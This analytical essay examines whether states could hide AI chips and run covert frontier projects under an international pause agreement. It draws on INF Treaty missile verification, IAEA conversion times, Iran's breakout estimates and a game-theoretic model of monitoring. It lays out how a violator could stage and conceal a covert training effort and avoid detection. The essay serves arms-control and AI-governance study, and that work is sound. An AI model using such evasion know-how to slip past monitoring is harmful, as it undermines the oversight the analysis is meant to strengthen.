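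In one branch of the story, China cheats with about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly ten times as many as in 2026, and about half of them are used for AI research and development. A hidden stock of that size is plausible, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is larger, and equals about a third of China's total compute. Hiding the chips from inspectors during an agreement would be harder than getting them past customs. At 2026 efficiency, 500,000 chips would need about 500 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to hide even a fifth as many chips.

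Accounts of the scenario give different figures for the hidden share. The 500,000 chips are 0.25% of the world's total. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave three million (1.5%) unaccounted for. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarise the plan, write that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that could be declared.

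The project's range probably explains most of the difference. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post about further research quoted the project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The project had 80% confidence in this range, which corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million chips out of 200 million. The reader gave the median as 1.5 million chips, and a reply pointed out that this figure did not yet allow for detection. The story's 0.25% would then be a case from the lower part of the range, and 1.5% would be the top, rounded.

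The percentages may also have different denominators, because the Astral Codex Ten post at one point applies the 1.5% to China's chips alone. China has about 14% of the world's compute on the 2026 estimates. If that share held in 2029, 1.5% of its chips would be about 420,000, close to the number in the story. The explanation based on the range seems more likely, since the quoted estimate explicitly refers to the world's compute, but the summary is loose enough to allow either.

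### Why so large a project might still be slow

At 40% of their rated speed, 500,000 H100-equivalents perform 2 × 10^20 operations a second. The covert project would therefore pass 10^27 FLOP in 58 days, exceeding the highest cap in any of the proposals. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The post gives this estimate for a project with a 1.5% share, so one with 0.25% should take longer.

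Both calculations can be right because they measure progress towards different things. A run of 10^27 FLOP is only about twice as large as the largest runs of 2025, and developers with 100 million chips would have far exceeded it by 2029. To overtake them, the covert project would need an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. That requires a great many experiments, which use compute. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that having ten times less compute for research makes the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

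Suppose that a developer with 50 million chips could complete this process in a year. The covert project has 500,000, a hundredth as many. If each tenfold reduction makes the process six times slower, the covert project would need 6 × 6 = 36 years. The ends of the confidence interval give 12 and 64 years. With three million hidden chips, the best guess falls to nine years, so the estimate depends heavily on the hidden share. The 50 million chips and the one year are assumptions, and nobody knows whether the rule still holds after the first factor of ten. But with almost any similar numbers, the process would take the covert project years, even though it can finish a very large training run in weeks.

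The plan is designed to widen this gap. The governments let legal compute grow but restrict algorithmic progress, because new algorithms can leak to a covert project and chips cannot. The hidden chips become a smaller share of total compute every year, and their owner cannot easily replace those that break down.

The covert project's position improves later in the scenario. In the mid-2030s, legal developers pause when their systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and spend roughly ten years working to make AI safe, while a violator would keep going. The Astral Codex Ten post treats hidden compute as one reason to finish the safety work within a decade or so. Another reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving. Once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous system, any state could be hiding enough of it, and an agreement that doesn't depend on trust becomes impossible.

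### Doubts and objections

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is uncertain. Members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they think further work could improve the analysis considerably. They want better ways to limit what a violator could gain from distillation. They also say it is somewhat important to the plan that the parties can eventually agree on whether anyone could steal a model. This seems more than somewhat important, because a covert project with a stolen frontier model would start at the same level as the legal developers, which would remove a large part of the expected delay.

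The reader who quoted the diversion estimate thought the hidden compute was alarming in itself. On a common but very uncertain estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, which is also the speed of one H100. A covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would then have the computing power of 1.5 million brains, and the reader feared that it could use this to raise a simulated mind at a hundred times human speed. The project behind the plan replied that algorithms spread to covert projects and compute does not, which is why the plan expands legal compute. This is a good answer to the fear that China would take the lead, but it doesn't really address the reader's fear that the hidden chips were enough to build something dangerous however many chips everyone else had. The reader also asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden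 algorithms.

Another critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, expected researchers to find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The critic wanted to restrict the publication of AI research, whereas the plan requires research to be public. Defenders of the plan replied that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, and one participant said, without citing evidence, that about 90% of that progress depends on large amounts of compute. If publication were restricted and only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could also run it without the other noticing. The disagreement is mostly about how likely such an algorithm is. If somebody finds one, neither estimates based on 500,000 chips nor a cap on training compute would be of much use.

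Tom Davidson objects that the plan piles up "dry tinder", because if the agreement collapsed, states could quickly turn their huge stocks of legal chips to the research it had prevented. The AI Futures Project, which summarises his critique, takes this seriously and is interested in a version that mainly limits compute and leaves algorithms alone. Such a version would also be easier to enforce, and one commenter thought it might gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

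With few legal chips in the world, a collapse of the agreement would be less dangerous, but hidden chips would give a violator a larger advantage. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.05% of a stock of 200 million. If states had dismantled most of their chips, the same cluster might be the largest in the world, and a violator could take the lead with a stock that would be negligible in *Plan A*. The parties would have to choose between these risks, based partly on whether they expect the agreement to collapse or someone to cheat while it lasts.

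The plan looks better under the National Academy's comparison with no treaty at all. Without an agreement, China would have 14% of 200 million chips, or about 28 million, to use openly, more than fifty times as many as the covert project has. American companies would have many more, and nobody would be obliged to pause.

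## Readiness: how close a hidden project is to use

Readiness depends on the steps left before a violator can use what it has hidden. Suppose two states each hide 10,000 H100-equivalents. One keeps them in crates, while the other is nine months into a training run. Both could eventually train the same model, but the second is much closer to having it.

Warning time differs from readiness because it depends on when the other parties find out about the project and how fast they can act. They may be able to stop a nearly finished project if they discover it today, but they can't stop one they never discover, even if its hardware is still in crates.

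### The missing SS-20s

When the Senate took up the INF Treaty in early 1988, its critics feared that the Soviet Union would keep a secret force of SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each. The Soviet Union declared 650. A New York City Tribune article in the declassified CIA file gives the competing American estimates, based on unnamed sources. The CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600 the year before, and raised their figure to 700 after the Soviet declaration. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated 1,000 to 1,200. A draft of the agencies' joint estimate gave 950, which would have meant 300 undeclared missiles. The article claims that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci pressed the DIA's director to lower his number, and that the director refused because he had seen no new evidence.

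Much of the disagreement was probably about spare missiles. A launcher is a large vehicle with a known base, but a spare missile can be stored in any building. The Pentagon assumed at least one spare for each launcher. According to Hafemeister, the Soviet Union eventually destroyed 509 SS-20 launchers and 654 missiles, or about 1.3 missiles per launcher. One spare per launcher would have meant 1,018 missiles, which is within the DIA's range. Before the treaty was signed, the House Intelligence Committee had warned that American surveillance was poor at monitoring undeployed missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*.

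The Reagan administration could not prove that the Soviet Union had no hidden missiles, so it argued that any it had would be useless. Nitze said the Soviet Union could not keep up a militarily significant force without testing the missiles, training troops to operate them and maintaining their bases, and that the United States would notice these activities. Carlucci expected hidden missiles to lose their effectiveness quickly. His predecessor, Caspar Weinberger, made much the same argument about reliability, though he thought the Soviet Union would cheat and admitted that he did not know whether it had 200 extra missiles.

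If neglect cut each missile's chance of working from 90% to 50%, an attacker would need five missiles per target instead of two to be at least 95% sure of a hit. An arsenal of 300 neglected missiles would then cover about as many targets as 120 good ones. This assumes that missiles fail independently. They might instead all fail together because of a shared fault, which the attacker couldn't rule out without a flight test.

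The argument applies better to a surprise attack than to a threat. A government that wants to destroy every NATO airfield in an hour needs to know that its missiles work, but one that wants to frighten a neighbour may need only a reasonable chance that they do. It was also unclear how much training the treaty would prevent, because the Soviet Union could keep the SS-25, a longer-range missile with some very similar parts. Crews who practised with the SS-25 would presumably have kept some of their skills for the SS-20. Reason's *Trust But Verify* noted that the SS-25's sheds were only three metres longer than those of the SS-20, and suggested that SS-20s might be inside them.

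The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought the fear that satellites would miss significant violations was "probably" unfounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Today Will Urge Senate OK of INF Treaty*. The committee seems to have been right. American inspectors gained access to 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, according to Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. Hafemeister lists violations from a 1993 presidential report, which include some SS-20s that were briefly outside two elimination sites, but no secret force.

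So nobody learned whether hidden SS-20s would have become unreliable. But the 72 undeclared SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe are some evidence against Nitze's argument, because the armies that held them had presumably trained to use them, and American intelligence had not noticed.

### Conversion time

Nuclear inspectors assess readiness more systematically. The IAEA defines conversion time as the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its safeguards glossary gives the following estimates.

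| Material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of either, such as oxides, and mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as one significant quantity whether it is a lump of metal or spread through several tonnes of spent fuel. But a state with metal only has to shape it, while a state with spent fuel must first cut up the fuel, dissolve it and separate the plutonium behind heavy shielding. So the IAEA checks materials more often if they can be made into weapon parts more quickly.

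The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, including the conversion plant and the bomb's non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time needed to move the material to the plant and assemble the weapon. Conversion time therefore describes how far the material is from a bomb, and a poorly prepared state would take much longer.

Under the same assumption, the conversion time for AI is just the length of the training run. If the agreement is meant to prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP, the conversion time at 40% of rated speed is 290 days for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents and 29 days for one of 100,000. This is a sensible worst case for deciding how often to inspect, but it is less useful for judging a particular project, because the steps it ignores may take up most of the project's time.

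### A ladder for hidden AI projects

The table below includes those steps for a covert project attempting a 10^26 FLOP run on 10,000 H100-equivalents. All the times except the length of the run are rough guesses.

| What the project has | What it must do next | Rough time | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | Install them with power, cooling and networking | A few months in a suitable building, a year or more without one | Gaps in chip records, purchases, informants |
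| A powered cluster | Find people and methods that work at this scale | Weeks for an experienced team, a year or more for a new one | About 10 megawatts of power use, and cooling equipment |
| A team with working methods | Prepare the data and start the run | Weeks | Missing researchers, recruitment, small experiments |
| A run under way | Finish it | Up to 290 days | Heavy power use for months, repairs and spare parts |
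| A finished model | Post-train it, test it and install it for use | Weeks to months | Very little, since the model is a file |
| A model running at scale | Nothing | None | Power use, network traffic and the effects of its work |

Chips in storage are the furthest from use, but they are among the hardest to find because they consume no electricity and give off no heat. They can be installed quickly. In 2024, xAI said it had set up 100,000 chips in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days. A covert project would have far fewer chips to install, but it could not order transformers and chillers as openly.

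A powered cluster may be of little use without a competent team. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults. Engineers who had never managed such a run might waste months on problems that an experienced team would solve in hours. The team's competence is the part of readiness that outsiders can least easily judge from a photograph of the building.

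A violator can still benefit from a run that inspectors interrupt. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so they can restart after a fault. Halfway through the run, the project would already have a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the estimate for GPT-4. It could use that model, or move the file and resume training elsewhere.

The stages in the table can also overlap. If a project took four months to install its chips, six to develop its methods, nine and a half for the run and two to prepare the model for use, one after another, it would need 21.5 months. Developing the methods while installing the chips would save four months. If the state had prepared the building and the team before it diverted any chips, it would need only 11.5 months, or about three with 100,000 chips. A state that steals a finished model can skip most of these stages.

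### Why missiles and bombs are imperfect guides

Nitze could assume that secrecy would make a missile force worse, because missile tests are visible from space and a hidden force would have to go without them. The owner of a hidden cluster can test it indoors. They can run any harmless program to find faulty chips, and can try a training method on a small model before committing the whole cluster to a large one.

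Old chips may even become more useful. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the violator learns of the improvements, 10,000 chips stored for a year can then do what would have required 30,000 at the start. They may fall behind rivals' newer chips, but they come closer to being enough to develop any given dangerous capability.

Secrecy still has some drawbacks. A hidden model lacks the millions of users who discover a public model's mistakes. A model intended for cyberattacks might perform well against copies of a power company's software but fail against the real network, and its knowledge of vulnerabilities would go out of date as companies fixed them. These are reasons to doubt that a covert project would fully meet its goals, but they seem much weaker than the reasons to doubt an untested missile.

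The nuclear comparison fails most clearly after a model is finished, because its owner can copy it almost immediately. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a 100-gigabyte file. It fits on a phone, and the owner could send it abroad in under 15 minutes over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second.

Using the model widely still takes hardware. At about ten copies per H100-equivalent, sixteen chips could run 160 copies, which might be plenty for designing a weapon, while a million copies would need 100,000 chips. Seizing the cluster would therefore help a lot if the danger depended on running many copies, but very little if a few were enough. A project that still had its training cluster could switch it to running the model within days, so the last stage before use might be the shortest.

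### Readiness within the rules

States can also come close to a forbidden capability without breaking any rule. The INF Treaty allowed both sides to remove the warheads and guidance systems from their missiles before destroying the missiles. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, complained that the Soviet Union could simply put the warheads on other missiles. Carlucci replied that this would require some redesign and testing. The two men disagreed about how many steps it would take to reuse the warheads, but nobody disputed that keeping them was legal.

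Japan has no nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections, but it keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, or about a thousand significant quantities. The agency estimates that a fully prepared state could convert such material for use in a weapon within weeks. Most governments worry little about this because they trust Japan, but the same stock in a country they trusted less would alarm them.

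A compute agreement could create legal readiness on a much greater scale, which is the worry behind Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection to *Plan A*. Monitored chips already have buildings, electricity and experienced staff, so their owners would be well prepared on the first day after the agreement collapsed.

The scenario's developers have about 100 million chips for AI research in early 2029. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in seven hours. The covert project would need 58 days, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need eight years. No single run could use 100 million chips efficiently, but the gap between the developers and the hidden projects is so large that this hardly matters.

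According to the reply on the AI Futures Project's post, algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. This addresses cheating, but not Davidson's worry about what the legal owners would do once nobody was restraining them.

A better defence is that the legal owners would lack the methods. After years of restrictions, they would have far more chips than they knew how to use for forbidden work, and they would need time to do the missing research. But the project's own rule, that a tenfold cut in research compute slows research sixfold, suggests that they would not need much. They would have about 200 times as many chips as the covert project, so under the same rule that makes covert research slow, their research would go quickly once the limits collapsed.

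A 3% annual chance that the agreement collapses also adds up to 28% over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. A government that accepted this estimate should probably worry more about the monitored chips than about a hidden cluster of 10,000, even though only the cluster violates the agreement. If it thought the agreement was almost certain to last, it could reasonably worry more about the cluster.

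The parties could reduce legal readiness by adding steps between leaving the agreement and training models. The AI Futures Project wants work on "inference-only" retrofits, which would leave chips able to run models but not to train them. If undoing the retrofits took months of work at each data centre, a state that left the agreement would have to do that work before it could train on those chips. The retrofits would do less to stop models from carrying out research, because models do that through inference. The AI Futures Project also wants someone to examine how often comparable agreements have broken down.

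The paper also suggests encouraging algorithms that work only at large scale, because they would help legal developers and be useless to a small covert project. This might make the problem worse, because if the agreement collapsed, the states with the most chips could use the same algorithms.

### Whether to count people and methods

If a project needs the right methods as well as chips, an agreement that counts only chips will misjudge how close the project is to use. Ten thousand chips are more worrying in the hands of people who have trained frontier models than in a weather bureau. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed attempt to work out what inspectors could check besides chips. It describes 28 measures for verifying a ban on some kinds of AI research but does not specify which kinds to ban.

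Researchers are a more promising target for enforcement than one might expect. According to the paper, a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of them matter for frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if a large group stopped publishing or changed jobs. It also predicts that many researchers would obey the law, and offers an informal, speculative guess that criminalising frontier research would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. This figure may not apply to a secret government project, whose staff would have official protection and perhaps little choice.

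Methods are harder to observe. The paper cites a study of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, to develop. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days. No known technique could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert project would eventually need a bigger cluster to learn which of its methods work at scale.

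A violator might develop a method on a few hidden chips and then try to use it on a large monitored cluster, because most of the computing power is there. Inspectors could detect this by requiring the owners of monitored clusters to submit their training code and checking it for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. The violator would then have to hide the large run as well as the research. Outside tests of new models could also reveal an unexplained jump in ability, which would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

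To detect covert projects, the paper relies mainly on whistleblowers and traditional intelligence. It suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to an informant's family, which seems especially important in a closed society. Inspectors could interview researchers, and an international judge could authorise searches of their offices and computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for such searches. It lets members demand short-notice inspections of any facility, though no member has ever done so. The paper also includes polygraphs, but acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability.

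A government could use some of these measures, such as monitoring researchers' devices and reviewing their work before publication, against political opponents or commercial rivals. The paper acknowledges this risk, which is a good reason to be more cautious about restricting people than about counting chips.

Setting a numerical limit on researchers, as one might on hardware, would be a mistake, because experts can have innocent reasons for changing jobs and inspectors cannot confiscate knowledge. But people and methods should affect how seriously the parties treat a given number of missing chips. If 5,000 chips and 200 experienced researchers disappeared from the same country in the same year, the other parties would have good reason to investigate sooner than if only the chips had disappeared.

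Counting people will also stop being useful if AI systems take over the research. The paper predicts that their share of the work will grow substantially within several years, after which a covert project might need only chips and a copy of a sufficiently capable model. A state with a powered cluster could then develop working methods without recruiting anyone, which would leave no absent researchers to notice and fewer potential whistleblowers. The paper therefore recommends preventing the development of such models, or at least their spread. An agreement signed after many states had obtained copies would lack most of that protection, because nobody could be sure of getting the copies back.

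## Warning time: whether detection would come early enough

A violator keeps working while the other parties find out about it and decide what to do. Inspectors have to notice something, analysts have to confirm that it is a violation, governments have to choose a response, and the response has to take effect. A warning comes early enough only if all of this takes less time than the violator needs:

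detection + confirmation + decision + action < breakout time

Breakout time is how long the violator needs to reach, from its present position, the capability that the parties want to prevent. The response window is the time in which the other parties can still act to keep the violation from bringing a lasting advantage. Quick detection cannot make up for a slow response. If an analyst spots a hidden cluster within a week but governments argue about the evidence for a year, any violator with a breakout time of less than a year will already have the capability.

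### Nuclear timeliness goals

Under the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary, inspectors aimed to detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. The goal was three months for material in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The agency could set longer goals for a state once it had concluded that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

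These goals loosely follow the agency's conversion times. A fully prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. If it removed the metal just after a monthly inspection, it could finish almost three weeks before the next one. For spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goals equal the longest estimates of conversion time. Inspectors could therefore meet every goal and still discover a diversion when the bomb parts already existed, leaving no time to confirm it, decide on a response or act.

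The goals are less reckless than this makes them sound, because few states would be so well prepared. But they cover only detection, and they don't show that anyone could respond in time. The IAEA's 2022 glossary redefines detection time as the time available for detecting a step towards a bomb, which is closer to the inequality above but still sets aside no time for a response. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) had already reported a broad range of opinions among specialists on how to define timeliness, how much to require, and whether detecting losses faster was worth more than detecting smaller ones.

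### Iran's one-year breakout time

In negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the United States wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. It considered a year long enough to organise a diplomatic or military response, according to the Washington Institute.

The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a fact sheet on the framework reached in Lausanne that April, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal would extend it to at least a year for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It would also reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg.

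A simple calculation also gives about one year. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated that enriching natural uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* assumes that each of Iran's first-generation centrifuges performs about one unit a year. At that rate, 5,060 centrifuges would need about 12 months.

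Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas argued in The New York Times that the true figure was about three months. The Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, a rebuttal by Graham Allison and Gary Samore, quotes his three reasons. Iran could put its stored centrifuges back into use. It could keep enriched uranium in solid form and convert it back to gas within weeks, which would give it a head start. And it could make a bomb from about half the assumed amount of uranium, a claim Kuperman took from Cochran and Paine's 1995 study.

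The table below repeats the arithmetic for his claims about centrifuges and the size of a bomb. It leaves out the 300 kg of low-enriched uranium that Iran could keep, which would shorten all the times somewhat.

| Assumption | Time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|
| 5,060 centrifuges, full amount of uranium | 12 months |
| 5,060 centrifuges, half the uranium | 6 months |
| 5,060 centrifuges, plus 500 stored ones added each month | 8 months |
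| All 19,000 centrifuges from the first day | 3 months |

Five hundred centrifuges a month is about the pace of Iran's fastest year of installation, according to Brookings. With the full amount of uranium, Kuperman's three months would require Iran to restart almost 14,000 centrifuges immediately. In a reply on the Belfer Center's website, he denied assuming this and complained that President Obama's 12-month figure assumed Iran would restart none of them. Both sides have a point, and roughly eight months seems more realistic than either three or 12.

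Allison and Samore answered that the deal would not let Iran keep the solid uranium, and that a country building its first bomb would probably need more material than an expert would. They also said that inspectors would immediately notice anyone removing centrifuges from sealed storage. Kuperman thought this was obvious, since he was describing an open dash for the bomb. But it matters a lot for the timing test, because reinstalling the centrifuges would shorten the breakout time but also cut the detection delay to almost nothing. A breakout time of eight months with immediate detection gives other countries as much time to respond as 12 months with detection after four.

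Even people who accepted the figure of a year disagreed about whether it was enough. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh expected American agencies to take months to validate a report of cheating, the IAEA to take months to negotiate access, and the UN Security Council to take at least a few more to agree on sanctions. If each stage took three months, nine months would pass before the first sanction, which would then need time to hurt Iran's economy. The Crisis Group argued that there was little practical difference between six, 12 and 24 months, because the United States could launch air strikes within days. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that detecting a breakout, mobilising and responding would take at least six weeks (Roll Call, *Iran's Nuclear Clock Is Ticking*, 2013).

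These estimates differ mainly because they assume different responses to a violation. A government willing to bomb needs much less warning than one that relies on sanctions. Hayden and his co-authors doubted that the United States would use force, since it had never done so in response to an arms-control violation. The United States did bomb Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, but it had left the nuclear deal with Iran years earlier.

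A paper for the Council on Foreign Relations derived how much uranium enrichment to allow from how long a response would take. The parties to a compute agreement could do the same. If their whole response took eight months and the danger began at 10^26 FLOP, they could tolerate a hidden cluster of up to about 12,000 H100-equivalents, because a larger one running at 40% of its rated speed would reach that total in less than eight months. They would still have to decide which response to plan for. Robert Einhorn, a former American official, said that the length of Iran's breakout time would "come down to a political judgment", according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014).

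The one-year figure also covered only the facilities that Iran had declared. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, American intelligence thought that Iran would more likely build a bomb in secret facilities (a "sneak-out"). The margin also shrank after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran installed more than 1,000 advanced centrifuges. By June 2021, Iran could conceivably have produced a bomb's worth of material in a few months, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). The Arms Control Association (2024) considers the knowledge that Iran gained irreversible, so removing the machines alone would not restore the original margin.

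### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Iran's breakout time shrank after its nuclear deal began to fall apart, but Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that an agreement to pause frontier AI could lose its warning time even while everyone complied. The paper is a single-author preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Its results are illustrative, because Gan assumed the payoffs and costs that produce them.

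In the model, two countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. One is six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up if only the leader stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project and are inputs to the model, so they can't be evidence for it.

The follower can make progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. In symbols, with L for the leader's capability and B for the follower's:

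dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × r(B) + δ × (L − B)

The left side is how fast the follower's capability grows. On the right, a is the initial speed of its own research, e^(γt) is the growth of its research capacity after t months, and r(B) adjusts for AI's help with AI research, which increases with capability. The last term is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month and stops once the follower has caught up.

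Gan measures capability on a scale where 0 is an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader pauses at 0, with the follower about 0.058 behind. At first, the follower's own research would narrow the gap by about 0.0014 a month and diffusion by about 0.0062. As the gap shrank, the follower would have less to learn from the leader and would have to close the rest mostly through its own slow research. This is why a six-month lead takes 12 months to close.

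If both countries comply for two years before the follower starts to cheat, the gap is still 0.058, and diffusion still closes 0.0062 a month at first. But both countries have continued to install chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles research capacity, so after two years the follower has 16 times as much compute and four times the research capacity. Its own research closes about 0.0056 a month at first, so it covers the last part of the gap much faster. It catches up in 5.74 months.

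| Month when the follower starts to cheat | Capability gap | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 12.00 months |
| 6 | 0.058 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 0.058 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 0.058 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 0.058 | 5.74 months |

Someone comparing the two countries' best models would see no change over these two years, but the leader would have lost more than half of its time to respond.

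Gan's estimate that a follower needs only months and *Plan A*'s estimate that a covert project would need over a decade measure different things. Gan's follower has to close a six-month gap with a rival that is standing still, while *Plan A*'s covert project has to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Gan's follower also gets more chips every month. If a covert project had only a fixed stock of hidden chips, and inspectors prevented it from using any others, its catch-up time in this equation would be the same whenever it started. The parties could therefore slow the decline in catch-up time by keeping new chips out of a violator's reach, even if the legal total continued to grow. Better algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time.

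### How long both countries would keep the agreement

Gan then asks whether the two countries would choose to comply. The answer depends on four assumed payoffs, which are the same for both countries. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

The threat of a response has to be credible. In the model, a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own AI development, and Proposition 3 gives the condition under which it would. Here it would restart, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

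Proposition 4 sets a minimum and a maximum for monitoring. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it is caught in time, so it does better by complying if the chance of detection is at least 32%. Gan describes monitoring by its intensity m, the average number of findings a month that it would produce if one country cheated. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is then:

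P(detection in time) = 1 − e^(−mw)

A 32% chance of detection within 12 months requires a monitoring intensity of 0.032. Within 5.74 months, it requires 0.067, about twice as much. But monitoring costs each country 27 times the intensity, and each gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept an intensity above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. At that maximum, reaching a 32% chance of detection takes 6.89 months, which is the critical window. If the follower can catch up in less than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter it costs more than the agreement is worth.

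According to Corollary 1, the time to catch up eventually falls below any such critical value if compute keeps growing and the payoffs and costs stay the same. In Gan's main example, this happens at month 18.9. Different assumptions change the date considerably.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
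| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable. Both countries will then pay more for monitoring and are less tempted to cheat, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The figure of 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring marks when the game stops applying, not when deterrence fails. The pause in the model lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheating follower could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

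Section 4.5 of the paper considers rivals that are more alike. A follower with the leader's compute that relies entirely on its own research catches up in 4.4 months from the start, even though it is still six months behind. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, and an agreement could at least begin. If the United States and China become more equal, a treaty between them would therefore depend heavily on cheap monitoring.

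Even successful deterrence in this model falls well short of Nitze's standard. If the follower cheated anyway, a 32% chance of detection would leave a 68% chance that its breakout succeeded. A 90% chance of detection within 12 months would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. If each country spent the most it was willing to, the chance would be only 49% on the first day of the pause. Countries would pay for a 90% chance only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

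### A response that takes eight months

Suppose that detection takes four months, confirmation one, the decision one and the action two, for a total of eight months. If the follower starts cheating on the first day of Gan's pause, the response takes effect with four months to spare. If it starts in month 12, it can catch up in 8.61 months, which leaves the leader less than three weeks to spare. If it starts in about month 14 or later, the response is late, and if it starts in month 24, the response is more than two months late. The response time and the capability gap are the same in each case, but the follower catches up faster the later it starts.

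Detection time varies, so it may be better to ask how likely the warning is to come early enough. If detection takes four months on average, with the same chance of detection each month, and the other steps always take four months, the leader has an 86% chance of responding within a 12-month window but only a 35% chance within a 5.74-month window.

A fixed standard will therefore become inadequate over a long pause. The parties could demand faster detection each year, or schedule the restart earlier. They could also prepare the response in advance, which might be the easiest improvement. A government that had already agreed what evidence it would accept and what it would do could cut most of the two months for confirmation and decision.

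### How far to trust Gan's dates

The finding that the window shrinks seems much more reliable than any of the dates, because it follows from the equation whenever a violator's research capacity grows while the leader stands still. The date of 18.9 months also depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and a monitoring cost that nobody has measured. In the model, two countries could still race if each expects the other to cheat, even if both would be better off cooperating.

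Gan's checks show that the dates are sensitive to the assumed chance that a race ends in catastrophe, which is 40% in the main example. At 80%, the figure from the underlying scenario, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so the follower has no reason to fear detection. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible after some months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At 28%, the countries have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement lasts 0.1 months.

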